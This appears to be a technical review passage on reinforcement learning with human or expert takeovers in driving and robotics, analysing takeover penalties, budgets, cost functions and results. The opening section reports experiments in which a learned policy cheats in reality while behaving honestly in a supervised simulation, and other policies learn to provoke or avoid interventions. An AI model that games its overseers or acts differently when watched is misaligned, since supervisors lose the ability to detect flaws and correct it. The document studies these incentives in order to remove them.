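An algorithm that ignores replacement leaves the off switch alone and, for the same reason, drinks the whisky. Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested that the difference in behavior depends on whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa, which learns about the policy currently in use. Virtual Sarsa contradicts this explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores replacement.

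A third world, Simulation-Oversight, separates Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation, where honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1, and doing it for real, where they earn 2 and 3. In 10% of episodes it gets the opposite of what it chose. Before any real task, a supervisor runs the policy in the simulation, and if it cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task at a cost of 3. The results were the same in all 100 training runs:

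- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, cheated everywhere and had their real tasks aborted, which gives an average of −2.6 per episode.
- Empirical Sarsa also cheated everywhere but chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, for an average of 0.6.
- Evolution strategies produced a policy that worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality, for an average of 2.7.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring policies may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

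In all three worlds, replacement lowers the agent's reward, so the agents either avoid it or fail to. A driving guardian, by contrast, raises the reward. The theory applies equally to that case, but the experiments don't include an agent that seeks replacement.

### Why driving policies fail anyway

By this analysis, the human copilot method should have been safe without a penalty. Its value update uses the action the car performed and draws the next action from the policy, as Virtual Sarsa does, so it targets the value of the policy driving alone. The failure must therefore have a different cause from the one Li and colleagues give, which is that the Q-value belongs to the mixed policy. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method, repeats their explanation.

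One likely cause is missing data. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the right values assumes that the agent performs every action in every state infinitely often. They point out that ordinary random exploration doesn't guarantee this when something can replace the agent's actions. A guardian makes it impossible, since its purpose is to stop the car from performing dangerous actions. The car therefore collects no data on what happens when it drives off the road. A neural network estimates the value of doing so by extrapolating from actions that the car did perform, and near the edge of the road many of those are the guardian's successful recoveries.

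The human copilot method probably has a further problem, because it receives no driving reward. Each takeover raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action it overruled, and temporal-difference learning can spread the raised value to the steps that led there. Situations near takeovers then have high values, while a long stretch of uneventful driving adds nothing. The policy could learn to drive toward the edge of the road, even though the last action before the takeover has a low value.

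Robotics offers some direct measurements. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined HIL-SERL, which has no takeover penalty and also draws the next action from the policy. The episodes came from five tasks with a real robot arm, and all had succeeded after a human takeover. A separate network picked out the faulty stretches, usually just before the takeover. In those stretches, HIL-SERL's estimated values were on average 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the return that followed. That return includes the success the human secured, so an accurate estimate for the robot acting alone should have been lower than the return. *ReF-HIL* (2026) warns of the same effect in methods that train the critic on recorded returns.

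Liu and colleagues lower the value targets for the faulty stretch, with the largest reduction near its end. The reduction equals the amount by which the critic's value for the policy's action exceeds its value for the human's action at the moment of takeover, or zero if the human's action already has the higher value. This is a form of takeover penalty. Average success rose from 58% to 83%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. On the one task where they tested the parts separately, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the value correction.

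HIL-SERL's 58% also shows that training without a penalty doesn't always fail. Half of every training batch came from demonstrations in which a person did the task properly from the start. These probably gave the critic evidence that completing the task without a takeover earns reward, evidence that the driving policies lacked.

### Removing the incentive without a penalty

The incentive arises when an algorithm credits the policy with reward that the guardian earned. An algorithm can do this by recording the policy's proposal as the cause of whatever the guardian then achieved, valuing the next step by the guardian's action, or scoring the policy by the total reward of a shared drive. The first choice matters even for Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt note that if the algorithm records the policy's proposed action instead of the guardian's replacement, Q-learning treats the replacement as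 part of the environment and adapts to it.

In theory, using the performed action and the policy's own next action removes the incentive to provoke takeovers, but the missing data can bring it back. Imitation methods such as HG-DAgger avoid the problem because they copy the guardian's actions and never estimate future reward. Ending the episode at the takeover also works because the guardian then earns no reward that could be credited to the policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses this approach in its emergency-stop training.

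Teegavarapu and colleagues go further and give human-controlled steps a positive reward, much like the one that failed in the preliminary experiment for proxy value propagation. Their method, Q-OIL, keeps the bonus from spreading by training two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward $r$ alone. The optimistic critic adds a bonus $b$ on steps under human control ($I=1$), but takes the value of the next step from the task critic:

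$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,I+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it favours the human's actions in the states where the human performed them. The step before the takeover gets no share of the bonus, though it could get a large one with a single critic. If a person drives for 40 steps, the bonus is $b=0.1$ per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a single critic could add up to 3.3 points to the value of the mistake that caused the takeover, in tasks where success earns 1 point.

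In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew, and the method failed at high values. The reason was clear in a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, where the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal.

The two critics also worked with human supervisors, though nobody in these experiments supervised a car. On two tasks with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed 50% and 70% of test attempts, while the same kind of training without the bonus completed 0% and 30%. Human control also fell, from 25% to 18% of training steps on one task and from 24% to 11% on the other. In a separate comparison with four people supervising simulated arms, Q-OIL outperformed RLIF, which does penalize takeovers and failed to learn in the 8,000 to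 12,000 steps available. The critics don't account for all of Q-OIL's advantage, because it also imitates the human's corrections directly.

Separate critics stop the bonus from being credited to the mistake, but they don't penalize the mistake. The task critic still has no data on what would have happened if the guardian had let the car continue. Expert-guided policy optimization and the human copilot method compensate with a second value network that predicts the takeovers an action will cause.

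## Expert-guided policy optimization: a takeover budget with an automatic penalty

A fixed penalty per takeover is hard to choose, because the penalty needed to deter provoked takeovers falls as the policy improves. Expert-guided policy optimization (Peng and colleagues, 2021) instead has the designer set a takeover budget, the number of takeover steps allowed per episode, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to keep the policy within it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) had earlier used a similar idea, limiting how many times a learner could use a teacher's help so that its final policy would not exploit that help.

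### The constrained problem

With $I_t=1$ on takeover steps, as before, the method looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t I_t\Big]\le C .$$

Peng and colleagues set the budget to $C=20$ steps per episode. They equate 200,000 training steps with 11 hours of driving, so a step lasts about 0.2 seconds and the budget allows about four seconds of expert control. An episode can last up to 1,500 steps, or about five minutes.

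The constraint discounts later takeovers, but the rule that enforces it compares the undiscounted count with the budget. The undiscounted count makes more sense because, at $\gamma=0.99$, takeovers after step 160 alone could never use up a discounted budget of 20, even if the expert drove forever from then on.

A policy can still provoke takeovers and stay within the budget. In the invented example, where swerving earned 90 points with 40 takeover steps and driving earned 60 with 5, a policy that swerves in three episodes out of seven averages exactly 20 takeover steps, which satisfies the constraint, and earns about 73 points, more than a policy that never swerves. The budget removes the incentive to provoke takeovers completely only if $C$ is no higher than the number of takeovers the policy needs when it drives as well as it can.

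### The multiplier and the takeover critic

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\theta\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb E_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t I_t-C\Big)\Big].$$

While takeovers exceed the budget, a larger $\lambda$ makes the expression smaller, so the inner minimization raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty on takeovers. Once takeovers fall below the budget, the same minimization lowers $\lambda$ towards zero. The multiplier therefore plays the same role as $c$ in the invented example, except that the algorithm searches for its value.

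To use this penalty, the policy needs to know which actions lead to takeovers. The takeover critic $Q^C$ predicts this. It learns in the same way as the ordinary critic, with takeovers in place of rewards:

$$Q^C(s,a)\leftarrow I+\gamma\,Q^C(s',a').$$

For example, if a careless lane change leads to only one takeover, which starts five steps later and lasts ten steps, the lane change has a takeover value of about 9.1.

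A single critic could learn $r-\lambda I$ instead, but its estimates would go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives this as the reason for using separate critics. With two critics, a new $\lambda$ takes effect at once, without retraining either network.

The policy then minimizes the combined loss

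$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\;a\sim\pi_n}\big[-Q(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi_n(a\mid s)+\lambda\,(Q^C(s,a)-C)\big],$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the replay buffer. The middle term comes from soft actor-critic and keeps the policy random enough to explore, with $\alpha$ setting how random. Suppose overtaking has a Q-value of 52 and a takeover value of 4, while following has 50 and 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ the policy prefers overtaking, by 50 to 49.5. At $\lambda=1$ it prefers following, by 49 to 48. The $-C$ in the loss is the same for every action and changes nothing, so the budget influences the policy only through $\lambda$.

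### Ranking the expert's actions above the policy's

The ordinary critic still has no next state from which to judge an overruled action. Peng and colleagues get round this with a term from conservative Q-learning, a technique for learning from recorded data that lowers the Q-values of actions the recordings do not support. They apply it only to $\mathcal B_h$, the steps on which the expert drove:

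$$L_Q=\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B_h,\;a\sim\pi_n}Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B_h,\;a\sim\pi_h}Q(s,a)\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\big(y-Q(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

The last part is ordinary temporal-difference learning, with $y$ as its target. The part in large brackets compares two actions in the same state, so it needs no next state. Minimizing the bracketed part lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of the expert's actions. The policy's actions are fresh samples from the current policy, not the overruled ones, so this part weakens as the policy learns to drive like the expert in those states.

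The published weight on the ranking term is $\beta=3$. If the ranking term and the squared error count equally at some step, the Q-value of the expert's action ends up 3 points above its target, because $-3Q+\tfrac12(y-Q)^2$ is smallest at $Q=y+3$. Temporal-difference learning can pass some of this surplus back to the steps before the takeover, much like the bonus for human control that Q-OIL keeps in a second critic. The ranking term therefore probably adds to the incentive that the takeover penalty has to offset.

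### The controller

The ordinary way to adjust the multiplier is to add a fraction of the excess after every update:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+K_i\,\delta_k),\qquad \delta_k=\text{average takeover steps per episode}-C .$$

If $\lambda$ starts at zero and never hits the floor, it always equals $K_i$ times the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control, and it tends to oscillate. $\lambda$ keeps growing while takeovers exceed the budget, so it peaks just as takeovers fall back to the budget. The policy then becomes far more cautious than the budget requires, $\lambda$ takes time to come down, and takeovers climb again. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or a slow recovery from overshooting, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

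Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda=K_p\,\delta_k+K_i\sum_{j\le k}\delta_j+K_d\,(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1}).$$

The proportional term responds to the present excess and vanishes with it. The derivative term responds to a rise in takeovers, even before they reach the budget. Stooke and colleagues also show why the proportional term calms the system. Write $x$ for the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ for the excess. With integral control alone, learning follows

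$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+K_i\,g\,\nabla g=0,$$

which is the equation of a spring with friction $A$. The proportional term changes the friction to $A+K_p\nabla g\nabla g^{\mathsf T}$, and the added matrix can never reduce it. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at every cost limit they tested.

Peng and colleagues adopted this controller but explain it inconsistently. They first describe the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, but below their formula they equate it with the proportional term. The first description is correct, since setting $K_p$ and $K_d$ to zero recovers the ordinary update. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (2024), which uses the same type of controller, also describes the ordinary update as integral only.

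The published gains are $K_p=5$, $K_i=0.01$ and $K_d=0.1$. Suppose the expert drives for 60 steps per episode before the first update and 15 before the second. The change at the first update is measured from zero takeovers, as in Stooke and colleagues.

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover steps | 60 | 15 |
| Excess over 20 | 40 | −5 |
| Running sum of excesses | 40 | 35 |
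| Change since last update | +60 | −45 |
| $\lambda$ with floors at zero | 200 + 0.4 + 6 = 206.4 | 0 |
| $\lambda$ without floors | 206.4 | −25 + 0.35 − 4.5 = −29.15 |
| $\lambda$ from the integral term alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Stooke and colleagues apply the floors to the running sum, the change and $\lambda$. The formula of Peng and colleagues includes none of these floors, although their constrained problem requires $\lambda\ge0$. Without a floor, the policy in this example would earn 29 points for every takeover step as soon as it came within its budget, which is the incentive the method is meant to remove. Anyone implementing the method from the formula has to add the floor.

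With these gains, the penalty also works almost like an on-off switch. It usually disappears just below the budget, but one takeover step over the budget raises it to about 5 points for every takeover step, more than any of the break-even penalties in the invented example. At 206 points per step, two takeover steps would outweigh a successful drive, which earns about 390 points.

Stooke and colleagues divide the whole loss by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier does not change the policy too much. At $\lambda=206.4$, this gives the reward a weight of 0.5% and the takeovers 99.5%. Peng and colleagues' published loss has no such scaling. Some optimizers partly compensate by adapting the step to the usual size of the gradient, but the reward would still have almost no influence on the policy while $\lambda$ was high. Stooke and colleagues saw returns fall when a high integral gain made their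 multiplier swing between extremes. They also note that the gains depend on the units of the reward. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the gains must be too for training to stay the same, so someone still has to tune the controller before the penalty can adjust automatically.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

Each training run lasted about 200,000 steps. The scores below come from unaided tests on the 50 test roads, averaged over five runs. The expert itself came from a long training run with extra penalties for dangerous driving.

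The comparison covers three groups of methods. The first group used reinforcement learning without a guardian, either subtracting collisions from the reward or keeping them below a limit. The second group, conservative Q-learning and behavior cloning, learned from 250,000 steps of the expert's driving. Behavior cloning copies the recorded actions. The third group, DAgger and GAIL, also imitated the expert but let the policy drive during training. GAIL rewards driving that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's.

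| Method | Success rate | Safety cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.86 | 1.26 | 392 |
| Expert-guided policy optimization | 0.85 | 0.56 | 388 |
| Soft actor-critic, collisions in the reward | 0.68 | 8.68 | 346 |
| Soft actor-critic, collision limit | 0.65 | 2.21 | 334 |
| Proximal policy optimization, collisions in the reward | 0.41 | 3.93 | 294 |
| Proximal policy optimization, collision limit | 0.43 | 1.03 | 288 |
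| Constrained policy optimization | 0.21 | 1.71 | 194 |
| Conservative Q-learning on recordings | 0.72 | 0.24 | 374 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.57 | 0.13 | 362 |
| DAgger | 0.66 | 0.67 | 346 |
| GAIL | 0.60 | 0.68 | 310 |

The expert-guided policy reached its destination about as often as its expert and had less than half the safety cost (0.56 ± 0.35 against 1.26 ± 0.57), but the error ranges overlap, so it is not certain that the policy is safer. Behavior cloning had the fewest collisions, but its cars often failed to arrive and averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the expert-guided policy.

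Some of the other methods may simply have needed longer. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with collisions in the reward for a million steps, on a similar set of roads, and it reached a success rate of 0.82 with a safety cost of 0.73. That is close to the expert-guided result. The larger advantage of a guardian is in what happens before the test, since the million-step training caused about 2,770 safety violations, while Peng and colleagues report a training cost of almost zero per episode. (Both papers print identical figures for constrained policy optimization, so the researchers may not have rerun every method.)

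### Removing one part at a time

Replacing the controller with the ordinary multiplier update lowered the success rate from 0.85 to 0.67 and made training highly unstable. Without the conservative term the rate was 0.80, and without the driving reward it was 0.79. If the printed error ranges are standard deviations over the five runs, the controller's effect is about 3.6 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The effects of the other two parts are then 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that they help. Both versions without them had a slightly lower safety cost than the full method, 0.43 against 0.56.

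Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary update's oscillations depend strongly on its gain, but Peng and colleagues report only one version of that update. A better gain might have reduced the controller's advantage.

Without a driving reward, only the ranking term guides the policy whenever takeovers are within the budget and $\lambda$ is zero. Peng and colleagues suggest using this reward-free version as an imitation method. It outperformed the three imitation methods in their comparison, which had success rates from 0.57 to 0.66.

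### A small trial with a person

Peng and colleagues ran a trial on a single map with a human supervisor. After 15,000 steps, the policy's success rate was 90%, close to the person's own 95%. Soft actor-critic with a collision limit reached 94%, but it trained for much longer and accumulated a safety cost of 452, compared with 6 in the supervised run. Behavior cloning never reached the destination, even though it used 15,000 steps of the person's own driving, far more than the person drove in the supervised run.

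The trial is too small to establish how well the method works with people. The 90% success rate has an error range of ± 0.30, which is exactly the standard deviation for individual drives that each have a 90% chance of success. The range therefore probably describes one trained policy and doesn't measure how much the result would vary with another supervisor or training run. The trial also used only one map, so it can't establish whether the policy would cope with unfamiliar roads.

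### What later methods kept

Later guardian methods from overlapping groups of researchers dropped the budget. The human copilot method of 2022 kept a takeover critic but fixed its weight at one:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal H(\pi_n)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the randomness of the policy and $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the takeover critic. Li and colleagues write that their experiments had led them to remove redundant parts, and they name the switch formula and the driving reward. They do not give a reason for dropping the budget, and their conclusion still credits "constrained optimization", although their objective has no limit to enforce. One plausible reason is that the method has no driving reward. The designers therefore control the scale of both critics, which makes a fixed weight easier to choose.

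TS2C, the method of Xue and colleagues that compares expected outcomes, has neither a budget nor a takeover critic. It subtracts 1 from the reward on the step before a takeover. Their theory gives a reason to want as few takeovers as possible instead of a set number. They bound the difference between the situations the mixed policy meets and those the learned policy would meet alone:

$$\|d_{\pi_b}-d_{\pi_n}\|_1\le\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_b}}\|\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)\|_1 .$$

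Here $d$ is the distribution of states each policy visits, and $\beta$ is the weighted share of takeovers, not the weight of the conservative term. For a given difference between the two drivers, fewer takeovers always tighten the bound, with no threshold at 20. TS2C limits takeovers through the thresholds of its switch. The fixed penalty brings back the problem the budget was meant to solve, since Xue and colleagues warn that the penalty may need adjusting to the scale of the reward in other environments. AGSA, their later method with a learned gate, also uses a fixed penalty of 1.

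Later papers use the 2021 method mainly for comparison. When Xue and colleagues tested it against TS2C, they kept the budget of 20 and the same three gains for every expert. This may have contributed to its very poor result with their less random expert, because the extra takeovers made the budget harder to meet and may have kept the multiplier high throughout. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) compares its guardian with "EPGO", apparently the same method, and reports that EPGO needed more takeovers.

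Later work has kept the adjustable multiplier more often than the takeover budget, but has used it with quantities other than takeovers. The 2024 lane-change method applies it to a general safety cost. *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) uses one to enforce a constraint based on an expert policy, and the self-aware guided exploration of Hu and colleagues puts a similar adjustable weight on predicted fear.

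## How the cost of a human takeover is assigned to actions

A trained expert guarding a policy can check every action before the car performs it, so the action it overrules is the one that triggered the takeover. People react late, so they may overrule an action that was already correcting the mistake. For example, the car might drift towards a row of cones, and the policy might be steering back by the time the supervisor takes over.

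Subtracting a typical reaction time would not fix this, because the delay varies too much. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which studies people using driver-assistance systems, notes that takeover time depends strongly on conditions. Many of these drivers also take over on their own initiative, as do people supervising a policy in training, so there is no warning signal from which to measure their delay.

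### How a late charge misleads the critic

Temporal-difference learning solves part of the problem by passing the takeover cost back to the drift. With a takeover cost of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, starting to drift ten steps before the supervisor takes over has a predicted cost of $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$. Staying in the lane has a predicted cost of 0 if it leads to no takeover, so minimizing predicted cost favors staying in the lane.

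In principle, wrongly assigning the cost to the correction does no harm either. The supervisor has already decided to take over, so every action the policy could propose has the same cost of 1. But a neural network has to learn this from examples, and its training data may contain only the correction for that situation. It may then predict a lower cost for actions missing from the data, such as continuing to steer into the cones. More data would correct this error, but an hour of human supervision contains few takeovers in similar situations.

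### The cosine cost

Li and colleagues designed human-AI copilot optimization to charge less when the policy is already doing what the person wants. The cost depends on the angle between the policy's action $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$:

$$C=1-\frac{x_nx_h+y_ny_h}{\sqrt{x_n^2+y_n^2}\,\sqrt{x_h^2+y_h^2}},$$

where $x$ is an action's steering and $y$ its throttle. If we draw the two actions as arrows, with steering on one axis and throttle on the other, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The cost is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

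If the policy proposes (0.1, 0.8), slight steering with strong throttle, and the person chooses (0.3, 0.6), the cosine is $0.51/(0.806\times0.671)\approx0.94$ and the cost is about 0.06. If the person instead brakes, with (0.3, −0.8), the cosine is $-0.61/(0.806\times0.854)\approx-0.89$ and the cost is about 1.89.

| Situation | Policy's action | Human's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accelerate, human steers more | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.06 |
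| Policy accelerates, human brakes | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.8) | 1.89 |
| Late takeover, policy already correcting | (0.2, −0.7) | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.001 |
| Policy brakes lightly, human brakes hard | (0, −0.1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

In the late takeover, the cosine assigns almost no cost to the correction, as intended. But the mistake that made the takeover necessary also receives almost no cost, because temporal-difference learning has hardly any cost to carry back to it.

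The last row shows another weakness, which is that the cosine does not depend on the lengths of the action vectors. Braking far too gently therefore receives no penalty. But steering 0.01 to the left when the person steers 0.01 to the right receives a penalty of 2, although the car would hardly react to either.

The method assigns this cost only to the first step of a takeover and sets it to zero on the rest. Li and colleagues reason that the action at that moment is the one that went against the person's intention. This is in tension with their argument for the cosine, that the faulty action may have come earlier. A takeover critic, like the one in expert-guided policy optimization, then spreads the cost to earlier steps. A training step lasts about 0.1 seconds, and a cost of 1.89 is still about 1.71 one second, or about ten steps, before the takeover.

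The method has no driving reward. In its place, the policy maximizes a proxy value, a Q-value learned from the human's actions. The proxy critic minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\Big[\big(y-Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2+I(s,a_n)\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat a$ is the action the car performed. The target $y$ contains only the discounted value of the next step and a bonus for randomness. The second term ranks the human's action above the policy's, much as in expert-guided policy optimization, but it uses the overruled action from the replay buffer instead of a fresh sample from the current policy.

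This ranking term applies on every takeover step, so it penalizes an overruled action in addition to the cosine cost. When the two actions are similar, however, raising the value of one and lowering the value of the other nearly cancel out in a smooth network. Like the cosine cost, the ranking term therefore only slightly penalizes a policy that is already correcting itself.

### Results with human supervisors

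Li and colleagues trained the policy three times in MetaDrive, with one person supervising each run at a steering wheel. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for an average of 8,316 of those steps. In tests on new roads without human help, the policies had a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.04 and an average safety cost of 0.79 per episode. Each training run had about 30 safety violations in total.

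Two imitation methods without a takeover penalty did worse despite using more human data. HG-DAgger reached a success rate of 0.04, and intervention weighted regression, which gives the human's corrections extra weight, reached 0.64. Each used 50,000 steps, including 30,000 from demonstrations recorded beforehand. These comparisons provide little evidence about the penalty's effect, because the methods differ in many other ways and Li and colleagues ran each only once.

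The policy also learned from its human supervisors to drive slowly and often give way at intersections, because people tend to slow the car down when they take over. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

They also tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, using a top-down view of the road as input. They trained the policy in one simulated town and tested it in another. After 8,000 steps, or ten minutes, it had a success rate of 0.35. Proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed 500,000 steps and a driving reward to reach the same rate, and its policy had 80.8 safety violations in the test, compared with 11.8 for the human-guided policy. A success rate of 0.35 is low, so this experiment is better evidence of fast learning than of good driving.

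*HAIM-DRL* keeps the cosine cost and applies it at the first step of a takeover. It adds a second cost for manoeuvres that disturb the traffic behind the car, and estimates the disturbance by simulating how the following drivers would respond. Its success rate was 0.85 ± 0.03, against 0.83 ± 0.07 for the copilot method in the same researchers' tests. That difference is too small to show that the second cost helps the car reach its destination, though that cost is mainly meant to make traffic smoother.

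### A constant cost and a car that stands still

An alternative to the cosine is to assign a cost of 1 to every takeover. When Li and colleagues tried this, the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.00, and they report that the car learned to stay at its starting point. *HAIM-DRL* reports the same behavior after the same change, with a success rate of 0.02.

Li and colleagues say the policy parks because of the timing of the takeovers. If a constant penalty often falls on correct actions, the policy cannot learn how to drive without being penalized. The lack of a driving reward probably contributes, because a policy that parks loses no reward by not making progress.

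A parked car may also cause fewer takeovers. Suppose a supervisor waits 20 seconds before taking over a parked car, while a moving car under an unskilled policy needs help every 5 seconds. If each takeover adds a penalty of 1 at its start and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total counted from a takeover is about 1.2 for the parked car and 2.5 for the moving one, so the policy is penalized less for parking.

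The cosine cost can reverse this. A policy that brakes when the person wants to pull away proposes almost the opposite of the human's action, so each takeover has a cost close to 2. For a moving car whose actions roughly match the human's, the cost might be only 0.06. The totals are then about 2.3 for parking and 0.15 for driving. The cosine cost may therefore prevent the standstill by penalizing parking more than driving, even if it does nothing about late reactions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and replacing the cosine with 1 may also have changed the average size of the penalty.

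Li and colleagues ran the constant-cost version only once, which is another reason for caution. Their test cars also had an average return of 23, so at least some must have moved, because a car that never moved would earn almost nothing. *HAIM-DRL* likewise states that the car did not move, but a parked car cannot have a success rate of 0.02.

*HAIM-DRL* may not be an independent confirmation either. Both papers also tested a supervisor who takes over rarely but drives for a long time, and they report the same success rate, 0.397, with returns of 220.03 and 219.0 and safety costs of 0.867 and 0.865. Such close agreement would be surprising between two single runs with different people.

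### Charging a takeover once or for as long as it lasts

The copilot method had a success rate of 0.83 with frequent short takeovers and 0.397 with rare long ones, which suggests that the supervisor's style matters a great deal. Li and colleagues point out that long takeovers make the cost sparse. If a person takes over only a few times in an hour, the policy has few instances of the cost to learn from, even if the person drives for much of that hour.

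Charging only the start of a takeover has a further problem, which the invented example of driving and swerving makes clear. Driving earned 60 points with 5 takeover steps and swerving earned 90 with 40, so a cost above 0.86 per step was enough to deter the swerve. Now suppose the 5 steps consist of two short takeovers, while the swerve leads to one takeover of 40 steps. With a cost $c$ per takeover, regardless of length, the totals are

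$$\text{driving: }60-2c,\qquad \text{swerving: }90-c .$$

Swerving scores $30+c$ points more than driving, so no penalty is large enough to prevent it, and a larger penalty makes it more attractive. If the person instead gave control back every 5 steps and the policy swerved each time, the swerving episode would contain eight takeovers. Driving would then score higher if $60-2c>90-8c$, which means $c>5$. Whether the penalty works therefore depends partly on how soon the person gives control back.

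TS2C avoids this dependence. Xue and colleagues describe their penalty as a negative reward one step before the guardian intervenes. Their published update, however, subtracts it on every step whose next state is under the guardian's control:

$$r-\lambda\,I(s'),\qquad \lambda=1 ,$$

where $I(s')=1$ if the guardian controls the next state. A takeover of 40 steps therefore costs 40. Most of these charges land on the guardian's own actions, but temporal-difference learning carries them back. The step before the takeover receives a total charge of about 33 at $\gamma=0.99$, compared with 4.9 for a takeover of 5 steps. The disadvantage is that the same mistake costs more if a cautious guardian keeps control for longer than necessary.

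This works because TS2C's value update draws the next action from the mixed policy. The value of a swerve then includes the reward the guardian will earn and the penalties for the time it spends driving. Including the guardian's reward also creates the incentive to provoke takeovers, so the penalty is needed to counter that incentive. When Xue and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the penalty was important to performance.

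Two methods from robotics penalize the start of a takeover, as the copilot method does. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to all other steps. The robot performed the action on that last step, so the algorithm has the next state it needs to learn from the penalty. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) applies penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 to the last three steps before a takeover, with the largest on the step closest to the takeover. It does this only for the first two takeovers in an episode.

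For the two behaviours in the example, the undiscounted charges are:

| Method | Driving: two takeovers, 5 steps in all | Swerving: one takeover of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Xue and colleagues | 5 | 40 |
| Luo and colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Only TS2C is certain to assign a larger penalty to the swerve. The other methods are partly protected because their critics value the next step using the policy's own action, but missing data can still restore the incentive to provoke a takeover. The arithmetic is also a worst case, since it assumes that the person keeps driving for a long time after a provoked takeover.

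### Good judgement without good driving

The cosine cost uses the human's action as the standard of good driving. If the person panics and steers in the wrong direction, the policy can receive a cost of up to 2 for proposing the correct direction, and the ranking term also lowers the value of that proposal.

Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on the quality of the human's correction. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. RLIF therefore uses the decision to take over as its only reward, so people need to recognize bad behaviour but do not have to correct it well.

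In their simulations, one trained policy supplies the corrections and a separate Q-value judges them. A takeover begins with probability 0.95 if the judge rates the expert's action better than the learner's by more than a margin, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Luo and colleagues could therefore vary the quality of the driving and of the judgement independently. On a simulated two-legged walker, with 100 as the score of a reference expert, they found:

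| Expert's own score | Source of the takeover decision | RLIF's final score |
|---|---|---|
| about 110 | best judge | 109 |
| about 20 | best judge | 103 |
| about 20 | medium judge | 67 |
| about 20 | poor judge | 34 |
| about 20 | random timing | 19 |

The expert's skill made almost no difference when the judge was good, but results with a weak expert depended heavily on the quality of the judge. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, scored 12 with the weak expert.

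But the timing of takeovers cannot be the only reason that RLIF did so much better than its weak experts. The judge compares the learner only with the weak expert, so a policy that copied that expert exactly would trigger no more takeovers than an excellent one. The replay buffer also started with demonstrations from a much better policy (ten for the walker), all labelled with the highest available reward, 0. These demonstrations probably supplied some of the skill.

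The method also worked with a real person and a robot arm, starting from only five imperfect demonstrations of each task. It learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

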